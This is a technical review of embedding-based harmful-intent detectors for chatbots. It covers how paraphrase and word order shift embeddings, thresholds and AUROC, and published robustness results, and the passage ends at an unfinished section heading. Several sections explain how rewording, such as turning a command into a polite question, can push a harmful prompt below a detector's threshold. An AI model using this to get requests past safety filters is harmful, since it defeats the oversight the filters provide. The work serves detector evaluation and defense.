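# How Paraphrase and Word Order Affect Harmful-Intent Detectors Built on Text Embeddings

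## How an embedding-based detector judges a prompt, and what counts as the same meaning

Before an AI chatbot answers a prompt (the request a user types), a program called a harmful-intent detector checks whether the prompt asks for something dangerous or forbidden. Many detectors work in two steps. A neural network turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the whole text, and a simpler component then classifies the prompt using only those numbers. Developers train the network to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. This training is imperfect, so the numbers also change with the choice and order of words, and a large enough change makes the detector allow a reworded request that it would otherwise block.

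### From text to verdict

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector. Given the harmless prompt "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", the program first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt yields about eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the question mark. The tokens then go into the encoder, the neural network that produces the embedding. Reflex-Guard uses BGE-small, a ready-made encoder with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For each token, the encoder outputs a vector, an ordered list of 384 numbers. Each vector depends on the token, its position and the surrounding tokens, so "knife" gets different numbers after "kitchen" than after "hunting".

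The next step, pooling, combines the eight vectors into one. Reflex-Guard uses mean pooling, so the first number of the embedding is the mean of the eight vectors' first numbers, and so on through all 384. The program then divides the result by its length, so every embedding has length 1 and embeddings differ only in direction.

The classifier head, a small trained model, then turns the embedding into a harm score. The simplest head that Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues tried is logistic regression. It multiplies each of the embedding's 384 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a raw score z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The detector flags a prompt if its score reaches a set threshold. Reflex-Guard blocks a prompt when p reaches 0.25.

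Suppose the knife question gets a z of −3. Then p is about 0.05, and the detector allows the prompt. If someone asks instead for "the best way to put an edge on a blade", the new wording might raise z to −1. Then p is 0.27, and the detector blocks a question about kitchen tools. These two z values are invented, but the real system uses the same arithmetic. Its threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a z of about −1.1, and any rewording that moves the embedding across that border changes the verdict. A change of verdict between a text and its paraphrase is called a label flip. For a harmful prompt, the dangerous flip is from "block" to "allow".

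Encoders like this one descend from a design that *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced to make sentence comparison faster. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, compared sentences well, but it had to process each pair together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took nearly 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych instead ran each sentence through the network once, pooled the output into a single vector and compared the vectors. Processing the same 10,000 sentences took about five seconds, and comparing their vectors took about a hundredth of a second.

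BERT's pooled output tracked meaning poorly. When Reimers and Gurevych compared it with human ratings of sentence similarity, averaged BERT vectors had a rank correlation of 0.55. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.61. So they trained BERT further on about a million labelled sentence pairs. Two copies of the network each processed one sentence of a pair, and training adjusted their shared weights to predict whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This raised the correlation to 0.75.

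The detector compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. When all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so ranking neighbours by distance or by angle gives the same order.

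Compressing each text separately makes comparisons less accurate. On a set of arguments about topics absent from training, the original BERT's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the single-vector version. Reimers and Gurevych explain that BERT can compare two texts word by word, while their encoder must map each text to a vector without seeing the other. An embedding-based detector has the same limit, and a frozen general-purpose encoder also compresses the prompt without any training on what counts as harmful.

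### Three kinds of detector, and guard models

Reflex-Guard is an example of a classifier head on a frozen embedding, meaning that the developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the head. They used 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The logistic regression head caught 94.7% of harmful prompts in the main test and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. Some developers train the encoder too. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained MiniLM, another small encoder, to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the operator's. Their classifier blocks prompts that score above the higher of two thresholds and lets those that score between the two continue with a warning attached for later checks.

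Other detectors search a library of known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers embed collected attack prompts, store the vectors in a database, embed each incoming prompt with the same encoder, and flag it if its similarity to a stored vector exceeds a threshold. The system in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) first condenses the prompt to a short statement of its "essence" and embeds that. One close match is enough to flag the prompt, and if nothing matches, the prompt goes on to a separate classification step. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) replace the library with a single point, the average of the embeddings of known unsafe prompts. The closer a new prompt is to that point, the stricter the safety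 instructions sent to the chatbot with it.

Geometric and outlier detectors judge a prompt by how its vectors are arranged or how unusual its position is. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses no harmful examples. It embeds about 40,000 harmless prompts with three different encoders, then measures where each new prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours, including whether it falls inside the region that harmless prompts cover and how densely they surround it. It flags prompts that lie too far from normal use. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) feeds two geometric features to a small classifier. The first estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring prompts spread out around a given prompt. The second measures how sharply the vectors turn from one word to the next, so this detector takes word order into account.

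How well a geometric score works depends on what it compares the text with. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports experiments on chatbot replies, not prompts. Across four encoders, closeness to the centre of safe examples was a weak signal of safety, and sometimes the closer replies were less safe. Simple features of style were better signals. Adding an explicit reference set for comparison improved the ranking.

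These kinds overlap. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses an encoder trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and compares two decision rules on the same embeddings: a trained classifier, and the distance to representative points called prototypes. The distance rule was only 0.30 percentage points less accurate on two benchmarks, and the gap was 1.76 points on a third. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the embedding. If a rewording removes that information, changing the decision rule is unlikely to recover it.

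Guard models are a different family of detectors. They are language models that developers fine-tune to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes one method, which attaches a classifier head to a pre-trained language model and trains the model on conversations with safety labels. Guard models also compute with vectors internally, but training them to detect harm changes the whole network, whereas a frozen encoder keeps its original, general-purpose measure of similarity.

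That training improves accuracy but requires more computing, which is the first reason developers turn to embeddings. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues report that their encoder and logistic regression head take about 38 milliseconds per prompt, 35 of them in the encoder, and average 53 milliseconds with all overheads included. They report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. A small detector also runs on the operator's own machines, so a hospital or law firm need not send its users' prompts to an outside moderation service. It can also work with little labelled data. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) uses 509 labelled prompts and a ready-made encoder. Developers can also add new attacks to a stored library without any retraining.

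The other reason is the hope of catching new wordings. A filter built on fixed phrases fails when the phrase changes, and Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues added their embedding classifier to address this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a review and test of injection detectors, concludes that trained classifiers handle paraphrased attacks better than rules do, though they raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks. But when Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues sorted the 32 attacks that got past all their defences, the largest group was 12 new phrasings that the embedding classifier had scored too low.

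### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a detector gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless prompts the scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.25, it flags all three harmful prompts and one harmless one, so its detection rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the harmful prompt that scored 0.3.

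Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can give an operator more false alarms than real ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, Reflex-Guard with its logistic regression head would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 535 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The seven scores above form twelve harmful–harmless pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.3 and the harmless prompt scores 0.4, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The choice of distance measure can change the AUROC considerably. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate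 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones by their distance from the centre of the safe texts. Plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.733, while a distance that corrects for how widely the safe texts spread in each direction gave 0.944.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a good verdict. If all seven scores in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.92 because their order would not change, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. Reflex-Guard had a similar problem. Its best head had an AUROC of 0.990 in the main test, but when Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues gave it 60 prompts that put a harmful request in a harmless-looking frame, the average score was 0.05. The detector missed all 60 at its normal threshold of 0.25 and caught them all when the threshold was lowered to 0.03. The team reports no false alarms at 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with the main test, where about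 one in twenty flags was already wrong at 0.25.

Many papers therefore fix the detection rate and report the false alarms at that rate. Ganguly and colleagues measure the share of safe prompts a detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive Twitter posts, their detector flags 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. Their safe prompts came from collections of chatbot instructions, so part of that margin may come from the difference between tweets and instructions.

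### What counts as the same meaning

Testing a detector on rewordings requires a rule for when two texts mean the same thing, but *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that no definition of paraphrase is universally accepted. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) calls two texts paraphrases if they have the same meaning, whether or not they use the same words and structures. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that logicians would require strict equivalence, while linguists accept approximate equivalence, or "quasi-paraphrase". Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations that generate quasi-paraphrases. Some definitions collected in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* are looser, requiring only that two sentences appear in similar contexts.

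Approximate sameness of meaning depends on the setting. Wahle observes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are interchangeable in many conversations, but "dog" cannot replace "chihuahua" when describing someone's dislike of chihuahuas, since that person may like dogs in general. For prompts, a practical criterion is whether the same answer would satisfy both versions. If a rewording makes a harmful request vague enough to be innocent, a detector that lets it through has made no mistake, and the tester should not count the changed label as an error.

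Shared words are not a reliable guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. The usual measure of shared words is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "The nurse gave the patient the medicine" has five distinct words, counting "the" once. "The patient was given the medicine by the nurse" means the same and has seven. They share four words ("the", "nurse", "patient" and "medicine") out of eight distinct words in total, so their overlap is only 0.5. "The patient gave the nurse the medicine" uses the same five words as the first sentence, so their overlap is 1.0, but the meaning is different because the nurse now receives the medicine.

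Wahle's examples show an even wider gap between word overlap and meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words but give the same advice. Dropping "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, yet the two versions have a word overlap of 6/7, or 0.86.

The third nurse sentence is a reordering, a change in the order of words or clauses that keeps most of the words. This one changes the meaning, but many don't, such as moving "tomorrow" from the end of a sentence to the front. Test builders start from an original prompt, called the seed prompt, and can control the kind of rewording by limiting how much the new version overlaps with it. If the overlap must be at least, say, 80%, little besides the order can change, so the test measures sensitivity to order. If the overlap must stay below, say, 30%, the test measures whether the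 detector can handle new vocabulary.

Researchers often set such limits in their instructions to a language model. Yung and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the words within each sentence of a prompt while preserving the meaning, and the requirement to preserve meaning acts as a floor on similarity. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), a study of embedding models for search, had a model write paraphrases in different wording and avoid near-identical phrasing, which sets a loose ceiling on similarity.

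Success on one kind of test is very weak evidence of success on the other. The clearest example is the TF-IDF classifier, a simple baseline that uses only the words and short word sequences in a prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build one by counting each word in the prompt, giving rare words more weight than words that appear in most prompts, and fitting a logistic regression to the weighted counts. If the classifier counts only single words, it gives every pure reordering of a prompt the same score. It would therefore pass a floor test with no label flips, but it could not distinguish the two active nurse sentences. It could also fail badly on a ceiling test, where most of the words it has weights for disappear.

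Neither limit ensures that a rewording keeps the original meaning. A floor of 0.6 would reject the faithful passive version of the nurse sentence and accept the one that swaps nurse and patient. A ceiling pushes writers towards less accurate substitutes. "A carer handed the sick man his drugs" reduces the overlap with the original to 1/12, but a carer need not be a nurse, and the original doesn't specify the patient's sex. A person or another model has to check separately that each rewording still makes the same request. Removing near-duplicates is ordinary good practice, and Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues did so for one set of attack prompts at a Jaccard similarity of 0.85, but a filter of this type that compares single words would delete every pure reordering as a copy.

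Test results also depend on how the rewordings are chosen. In a fixed test, the tester writes them without consulting the detector, and the result estimates how often rewording of that kind flips a label. In an adaptive test, the tester uses the detector's responses to pick each new rewording and stops when one gets through or the attempts run out. A detector can catch nearly every rewording in a fixed set and still miss at least one possible rewording of most seed prompts, which only a search is likely to find.

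## What embeddings keep and lose when words are replaced or reordered

A rewording changes a detector's verdict only by moving the prompt's embedding, so the distance and direction of that move matter. Researchers have measured this mostly on ordinary sentences, such as web questions, image captions and encyclopedia text. None of the tests below uses harmful prompts, but they use the kinds of encoder that developers build detectors on, and they change word order, vocabulary and meaning separately.

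### How word order enters the vector

The simplest sentence embedding is an average of static word vectors, such as GloVe's, which are fixed for each word. This average cannot depend on word order. For example, if "nurse" has the vector (1, 0), "helps" has (0, 1) and "patient" has (2, 2), then "nurse helps patient" and "patient helps nurse" both average to (1, 1). Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, shuffled the words of sentences and found that averaged vectors had no sensitivity to order. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses static vectors because shuffling a text changes the sequence of vectors but not the collection.

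A contextual encoder such as BERT gives "nurse" a different vector when the nurse helps than when the nurse receives help, so the average over all tokens can differ too. This depends on the encoder receiving each token's position. Without positions, the encoder would treat the sentence as an unordered set, and mean pooling would again produce the same vector for every word order.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measures how much word order affects pooled vectors by shuffling blocks of text and comparing the vectors before and after. For the language model T5, the cosine similarity was 0.906 with eight-word blocks and fell to 0.729 when words were shuffled individually. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. With T5's context-free token vectors, the similarity stayed near 0.90 at every block size. Averaging should keep it constant, although in theory it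 should be 1. Pooled vectors from GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less than BERT's. However, cosines are hard to compare across models because some models give nearly all texts similar vectors, so a similarity of 0.9 may be a large difference for those models.

Position information lets an encoder use word order, but how much it does so depends on training. *Symphonym* (2026) gives an example with letters instead of words. It describes an encoder that matches place names across writing systems and processes letters in sequence, so it can distinguish anagrams. Yet 70.5% of randomly scrambled names passed the threshold for a match, compared with 83.7% of genuine spelling variants. The training data had included names with swapped letters as correct matches, so that "Lodnon" would still match London, but had never included scrambled names as incorrect ones. In the retrained version, a genuine variant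 ranks above its own scramble 95.0% of the time.

Language models fine-tuned for other tasks were similarly insensitive to word order a few years ago. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa-Large labelled 90.6% of the pairs correctly. The team then shuffled both sentences of each pair in 100 ways, and for 98.7% of pairs at least one shuffle received the correct label. Someone guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, so a better measure is the average share of shuffles that kept the correct label, which was 70.7% for pairs the model had originally labelled correctly. A model that used only the set of words would score 100%. Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled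 correctly, and got 58% and 38% right.

The same team also trained RoBERTa to give uncertain answers on shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every shuffle the same label. Accuracy on normal sentences did not drop. So the network could distinguish shuffled text from intact text, but ordinary training had not required it to.

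Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) help explain why shuffling does so little damage in *Local Structure Matters Most*. They altered the text in a standard set of language tasks in about 50 ways, moving words, pieces of words or single letters. Performance depended much more closely on the share of neighbouring letter pairs that stayed together than on how far the letters moved. Changing "The scholar is typesetting" to "scholar typesetting is The" preserves nearly all of those pairs, because the words stay whole. For many of these tasks, whole words seem to carry most of the information a model needs.

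### When shared words outweigh meaning

Models trained on ordinary data learn that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 pairs from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs with identical sets of words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,463 pairs to correct this. A program swapped words of the same grammatical type, turning "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York", and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. Because swaps mostly change the meaning, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with high word overlap. Five people judged each pair.

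After training on the Quora pairs, BERT correctly classified 90.5% of new Quora pairs but only 33.5% of PAWS pairs from the same source. About three in ten of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than it would have by labeling every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on Quora. The same addition raised the PAWS accuracy of a bag-of-words model, which uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, from 29.0% to 30.0%.

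BERT processed both sentences of a pair together in this test, which an embedding-based detector cannot do. The model most similar to such a detector was an older recurrent network that gave each sentence its own vector and compared the two by cosine similarity. It reached 57.6% after the same extra training. Some of the gap arises because the recurrent network is weaker than BERT, so the result does not isolate the effect of using separate vectors.

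PAWS tests whether a model can reject false paraphrases that share many words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collects true paraphrases that share as few words as possible. The hardest test for an encoder combines the two by comparing a sentence with both a true paraphrase that shares few of its words and a false one that shares many.

In *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023) tested whether models rank a sentence's paraphrase above copies of the sentence with words swapped, at two levels of word overlap. They gave each sentence four candidates: a true paraphrase, and three copies with one, two or three pairs of words swapped. The copies keep every word but lose more of the meaning with each swap. In 63 such groups from the Quora part of PAWS, the true paraphrase had a 95% word overlap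 with the sentence, and one Sentence-BERT model ranked it first in 75% of groups. They then reduced the overlap to 60% by translating the paraphrases into German and back, and corrected by hand any that had lost the meaning.

The same model now ranked the paraphrase first in only 29% of groups, compared with 25% for guessing. A second Sentence-BERT model's score fell from 67% to 5%, while the score of BERT fine-tuned to process sentence pairs together fell only from 70% to 65%. The sample of 63 groups is small, but scores also fell on a larger set from Wikipedia, where overlap was reduced less. Many of the copies with three swaps are close to nonsense, which should have made the true paraphrase easier to find.

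Using a larger encoder helps only a little. *VISLA Benchmark* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 text encoders on groups of three image captions. Two true captions mean the same in different words, and a false one contradicts them while sharing most of its words with one of them. In one group, the true captions describe a horse pulling a trolley behind it and a trolley with a horse pulling it from the front, while the false one describes a horse pulling a trolley in front of it. An encoder passes if it places the true captions closer to each other than either is to the false one, so guessing succeeds about a third of the time.

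The best scores were 78.9% on 973 general groups and 52.8% on 640 groups about spatial relations. BGE-small, the kind of encoder Reflex-Guard uses, scored 72.1% and 48.0%. An encoder about 200 times larger scored roughly seven points higher than BGE-small on the general groups and four points higher on the spatial ones. Errors in the general groups again depended on shared wording. BGE-small ranked the paraphrase above the false caption 93.7% of the time when it started from the true caption that shared fewer words with the false one, but only 73.5% of the time when it started from the other true caption.

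In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of change in meaning separately. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one element by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. They gave 29 encoders an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an altered version. The altered version scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did in 31% of cases when the program substituted an opposite word, 29% when it added or removed a negation, and 21% when it swapped roles such as biter and bitten. The rate was only about 10% when it dropped a detail or used a more general word. The team excluded borderline cases by keeping only alterations that a separate model classed as clear contradictions. Two annotators checked 200 of these alterations and found that nearly all changed the meaning.

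Li and colleagues used two sets of paraphrases. Word overlap with the original averaged 0.90 for the paraphrases from PAWS and 0.40 for those ChatGPT wrote. The table shows how often six of the encoders placed the true paraphrase closer to the original than they placed the altered sentence.

| Encoder | Paraphrases with 0.90 overlap | Paraphrases with 0.40 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 96% | 82% |
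| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 95% | 70% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91% | 70% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 93% | 56% |
| LaBSE | 97% | 55% |
| komninos | 91% | 33% |

On high-overlap paraphrases, the komninos model, which averages static word vectors, looks as good as encoders that process context. On freely worded paraphrases, it is wrong two-thirds of the time. The sentence-t5-large model does much better, also with a single vector per text, but general leaderboards are a poor guide to which encoders will do well on this test. Of the 29 models tested, the one ranked highest on MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark, came nineteenth.

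In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, Karim (2026) finds the same weakness. Karim created about 300 cases in each of four fields: law, medicine, patents and finance. Each case has a statement, a paraphrase, and a near-copy with the opposite or a materially different meaning, often through one changed word, such as "increased" for "decreased". When Karim searched pools of 5,000 texts with the encoder E5-Large-v2, the misleading near-copy was among the ten closest results for 82% to 100% of queries. Similarity search with this encoder therefore routinely returned texts that reversed or materially changed the meaning of the query. Near-copies naturally rank high, so the result does not show that they outranked the paraphrases. Karim tested only this encoder, which is several years old.

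*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how close embeddings place negated and lightly altered sentences to the original. FastText, an older word-vector method, placed the negated sentences closer. Of the encoders tested, LaBSE separated the two groups best in English, although it scored no better than guessing on VISLA's general captions. Its strength may not extend to free rewording, because light alterations leave most words in place and LaBSE also did best in the table's high-overlap column.

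### Why training leaves these faults, and style, in the vector

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, showed why standard tests missed the problem. They retrained Sentence-BERT on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, but changed the second sentence of each pair so that the relations between its concepts were wrong, and kept the old rating. This model scored 85.2 on the normal similarity test, compared with 86.2 for a model trained on the correct data. A model retrained on sentences in random word order also scored well. The results show that capturing relations between concepts adds little to a model's score on the standard test. They do not prove that the retrained models' vectors contained no information about relations, because the underlying network had already learned from normal text.

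Contrastive learning, the usual training method, pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Most of the other texts are about something else, so topic and vocabulary are usually enough to separate them. If a paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original and unrelated sentences have 0.2, further training does little to raise the paraphrase's similarity toward 1. The remaining difference can include register (formal or casual), length, grammatical voice, and whether the text is a question or a command.

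Text length affects the vector partly through pooling. If a ten-token question has the mean vector h, someone might add a ten-token polite opening that leaves the request unchanged and whose mean vector g is perpendicular to h and equal in magnitude. The new mean is (h + g)/2, and its cosine similarity with h is 0.71. If the opening had only two tokens, the similarity would be 0.98. In real models, each token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, and vectors from the same text tend to be alike, so the actual shift is usually smaller.

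Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested how encoders handle changes in grammatical form. They had ChatGPT change sentences from active to passive or invert their order, as in "The championship, the team has won", and rate how close each new sentence was in meaning to the original. The similarity scores of 12 encoders matched these ratings poorly, with average rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23. These low correlations may overstate the encoders' weakness, because most such pairs deserve nearly the same high rating, so there is little difference in rank to reproduce. Some of the inverted sentences are also very odd English.

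Even a change that no reader would notice can alter a text's embedding. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some embedding models produce a different vector when a space is added before a word, probably because their tokenizers store the space as part of the token. Model size did not predict robustness. An encoder with 110 million parameters did well on single words without surrounding text, while one with 8 billion did poorly.

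### How a small shift changes a verdict

Let u be the embedding of a prompt, v the embedding of its rewording and c their cosine similarity. Both vectors have length 1, so the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). In this notation, the raw score of a linear head is z = w·u + b, with weights w and constant b. The rewording changes z by w·(v − u). This change can be no larger than the length of w times the length of the shift:

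|change in z| ≤ ‖w‖ × √(2 − 2c)

The change reaches this limit only if the shift is parallel to w.

If c = 0.95 and ‖w‖ = 10, the distance is √0.1, or about 0.316, so the raw score can move by up to 3.16 logits (a logit is one unit of z). A prompt with a harm probability of 0.90 has a z of ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20. In the worst case, the rewording lowers z to −0.97, a probability of 0.28. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the reworded prompt, while one with Reflex-Guard's threshold of 0.25 would still narrowly flag it.

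Rearranging the inequality shows that if a prompt's score is m logits above the threshold, a rewording cannot change the verdict as long as its similarity c is greater than 1 − m²/(2‖w‖²). With ‖w‖ = 10, a prompt three logits above the threshold keeps its verdict under any rewording with a similarity above 0.955, while a prompt one logit above it needs a similarity above 0.995 for the same guarantee. Shrinking all the weights and the constant in proportion would not help, because m shrinks too. The guarantee depends only on m/‖w‖, the prompt's distance from the border in the embedding space, and a greater distance extends it to less similar rewordings.

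The same reasoning applies to a detector that compares the prompt with one stored vector. That vector replaces w and has length 1, so at c = 0.95 the prompt's similarity to it can change by at most 0.32.

The worst case is very unlikely if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the weights. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)). With 768 dimensions, as in the smaller version of BERT, that is 0.029. The score then moves by about 0.029 × 3.16, or 0.09 logits, which changes a probability of 0.90 to 0.89 or 0.91. A random change this small would almost never flip a label.

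A shift partly aligned with w can lower the score far more. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the score can fall by 1.58 logits, which takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.65. At a cosine of 0.7, the probability drops to about 0.50. Such alignment arises easily in training. If most of the harmful training prompts are blunt commands and most of the harmless ones are polite questions, w will point partly along the line from question to command, because logistic regression gives weight to any direction that helps separate the two groups. Rephrasing a command as a question then lowers the score even though the request is the same. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* found that simple style features were informative about the safety of chatbot replies, and a head would learn this kind of pattern. High similarity between a prompt and its paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that they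 will score alike, unless the tester also knows the direction of the shift.

### Two opposite errors

A detector can fail by missing a change in meaning or by changing its score when only the wording changes. "How can I protect my neighbour from a scammer?" and "How can I protect a scammer from my neighbour?" contain the same words, so a detector that averages static word vectors must give them the same score, although only the second asks how to shield a criminal. "What would keep the man next door safe from a con artist?" means nearly the same as the first question but shares few of its words, and a detector may score the two quite differently.

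*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) reports both errors in a single model, which labels reviews as positive or negative. Reordering a simple sentence usually didn't change the label, but reordering the clauses of a complex one sometimes turned a correct label into a wrong one. Adding "not" to a positive review often failed to change the label when it should have. The paper's example of that failure, "The movie was not good and entertaining", is awkward enough that a human reader might be unsure how to label it.

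No threshold lets a detector that relies on similarity alone match a faithful rewording and exclude a false one that scores higher. Suppose a false rewording has a similarity of 0.95 with the original and a faithful one has 0.85. Any threshold low enough to match the faithful version also matches the false one. Li and colleagues found that the false rewording scored higher in about three in ten of their antonym and negation cases.

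A trained head can give weight to directions in the embedding that barely affect overall similarity. Karim's remedy suggests that E5's vectors contain some of the missing information. He trained a linear map from the 1,024 numbers of each embedding to as few as 11, to push each misleading copy away from its original and keep the paraphrase near. For the training cases, no misleading copy remained in the top ten, while 93% to 99% of the paraphrases did. A map with over 11,000 adjustable numbers could partly memorise 300 cases, but it also kept the misleading copies out when Karim reworded the queries, although it then found only about 79% of the correct texts. On texts from a different field, most of the maps ranked the misleading copy in the top ten for 44% to 85% of queries.

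Extra training on examples of syntax can also make a model worse at judging ordinary similarity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues added 10,000 examples for each of their two kinds of syntactic change to Sentence-BERT's training data. The model's correlation with the ratings on changed relations rose from 0.25 to 0.60, but its score on the ordinary similarity test fell from 86.7 to 84.4.

An embedding can become more sensitive to word order without following meaning more closely. Singh and Agarwal join a sentence's word vectors into a path and compute its signature, a set of numbers that includes the areas the path sweeps out. Reordering the words generally changes these areas, and the distance between signatures grew as the researchers scrambled a sentence more. These distances also correlated with letter-by-letter differences in spelling, at about 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the encoder MiniLM.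 MiniLM's distances correlated at 0.61 with differences in vocabulary, though some of that correlation is legitimate because sentences that share words often share meaning.

Singh and Agarwal present signatures as records of wording and order, not of meaning. A detector that relied on them could tell the two questions about the scammer apart, but it would also detect a change when someone merely moved "tomorrow" to the front of a sentence. The same applies to CurvaLID's measure of how sharply the vectors turn from one word to the next.

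## Classifiers on frozen embeddings tested on reworded requests

A trained classifier head can give little weight to embedding directions that reflect only style, depending on its training prompts. Early studies of such detectors did not establish whether their classifier heads did this.

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and embedded them with three ready-made encoders. They trained several kinds of classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it reached an AUROC of 0.764 on OpenAI embeddings. Logistic regression reached only 0.61 to 0.64, which suggests that no single direction in these embeddings separated attacks from ordinary prompts well. They split the prompts at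 random, and about 97% of the prompts came from one source before duplicates were removed, so the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. The results therefore show little about how the detectors would handle a reworded attack.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, examined the encoders themselves, without training a head. They compared 250 pairs of prompts that share most of their words but differ in safety, such as a question about stealing a car and the same question about the video game GTA 4. Some encoders give any two texts a high cosine similarity, so the team rescaled each similarity c using m, the encoder's average for random pairs of prompts:

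rescaled similarity = (c − m) / (1 − m)

A value of 0 means two prompts are no more alike than a random pair. A cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.64 for an encoder with an m of 0.721 and 0.89 for one with an m of 0.092.

Averaged over 11 encoders, the rescaled similarity was 0.59 for pairs that differed in context, like the car questions, and 0.64 for pairs that set a question about historical fact against a loaded one. It was 0.42 when a word had both a safe and an unsafe sense, and 0.36 for figurative language. The encoders separated different senses of a word better than they separated a real crime from one in a game. Kim and colleagues used only short, simple English prompts. A classifier trained on the embeddings might also still tell apart two prompts whose embeddings are close.

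### A test set with five kinds of rewording

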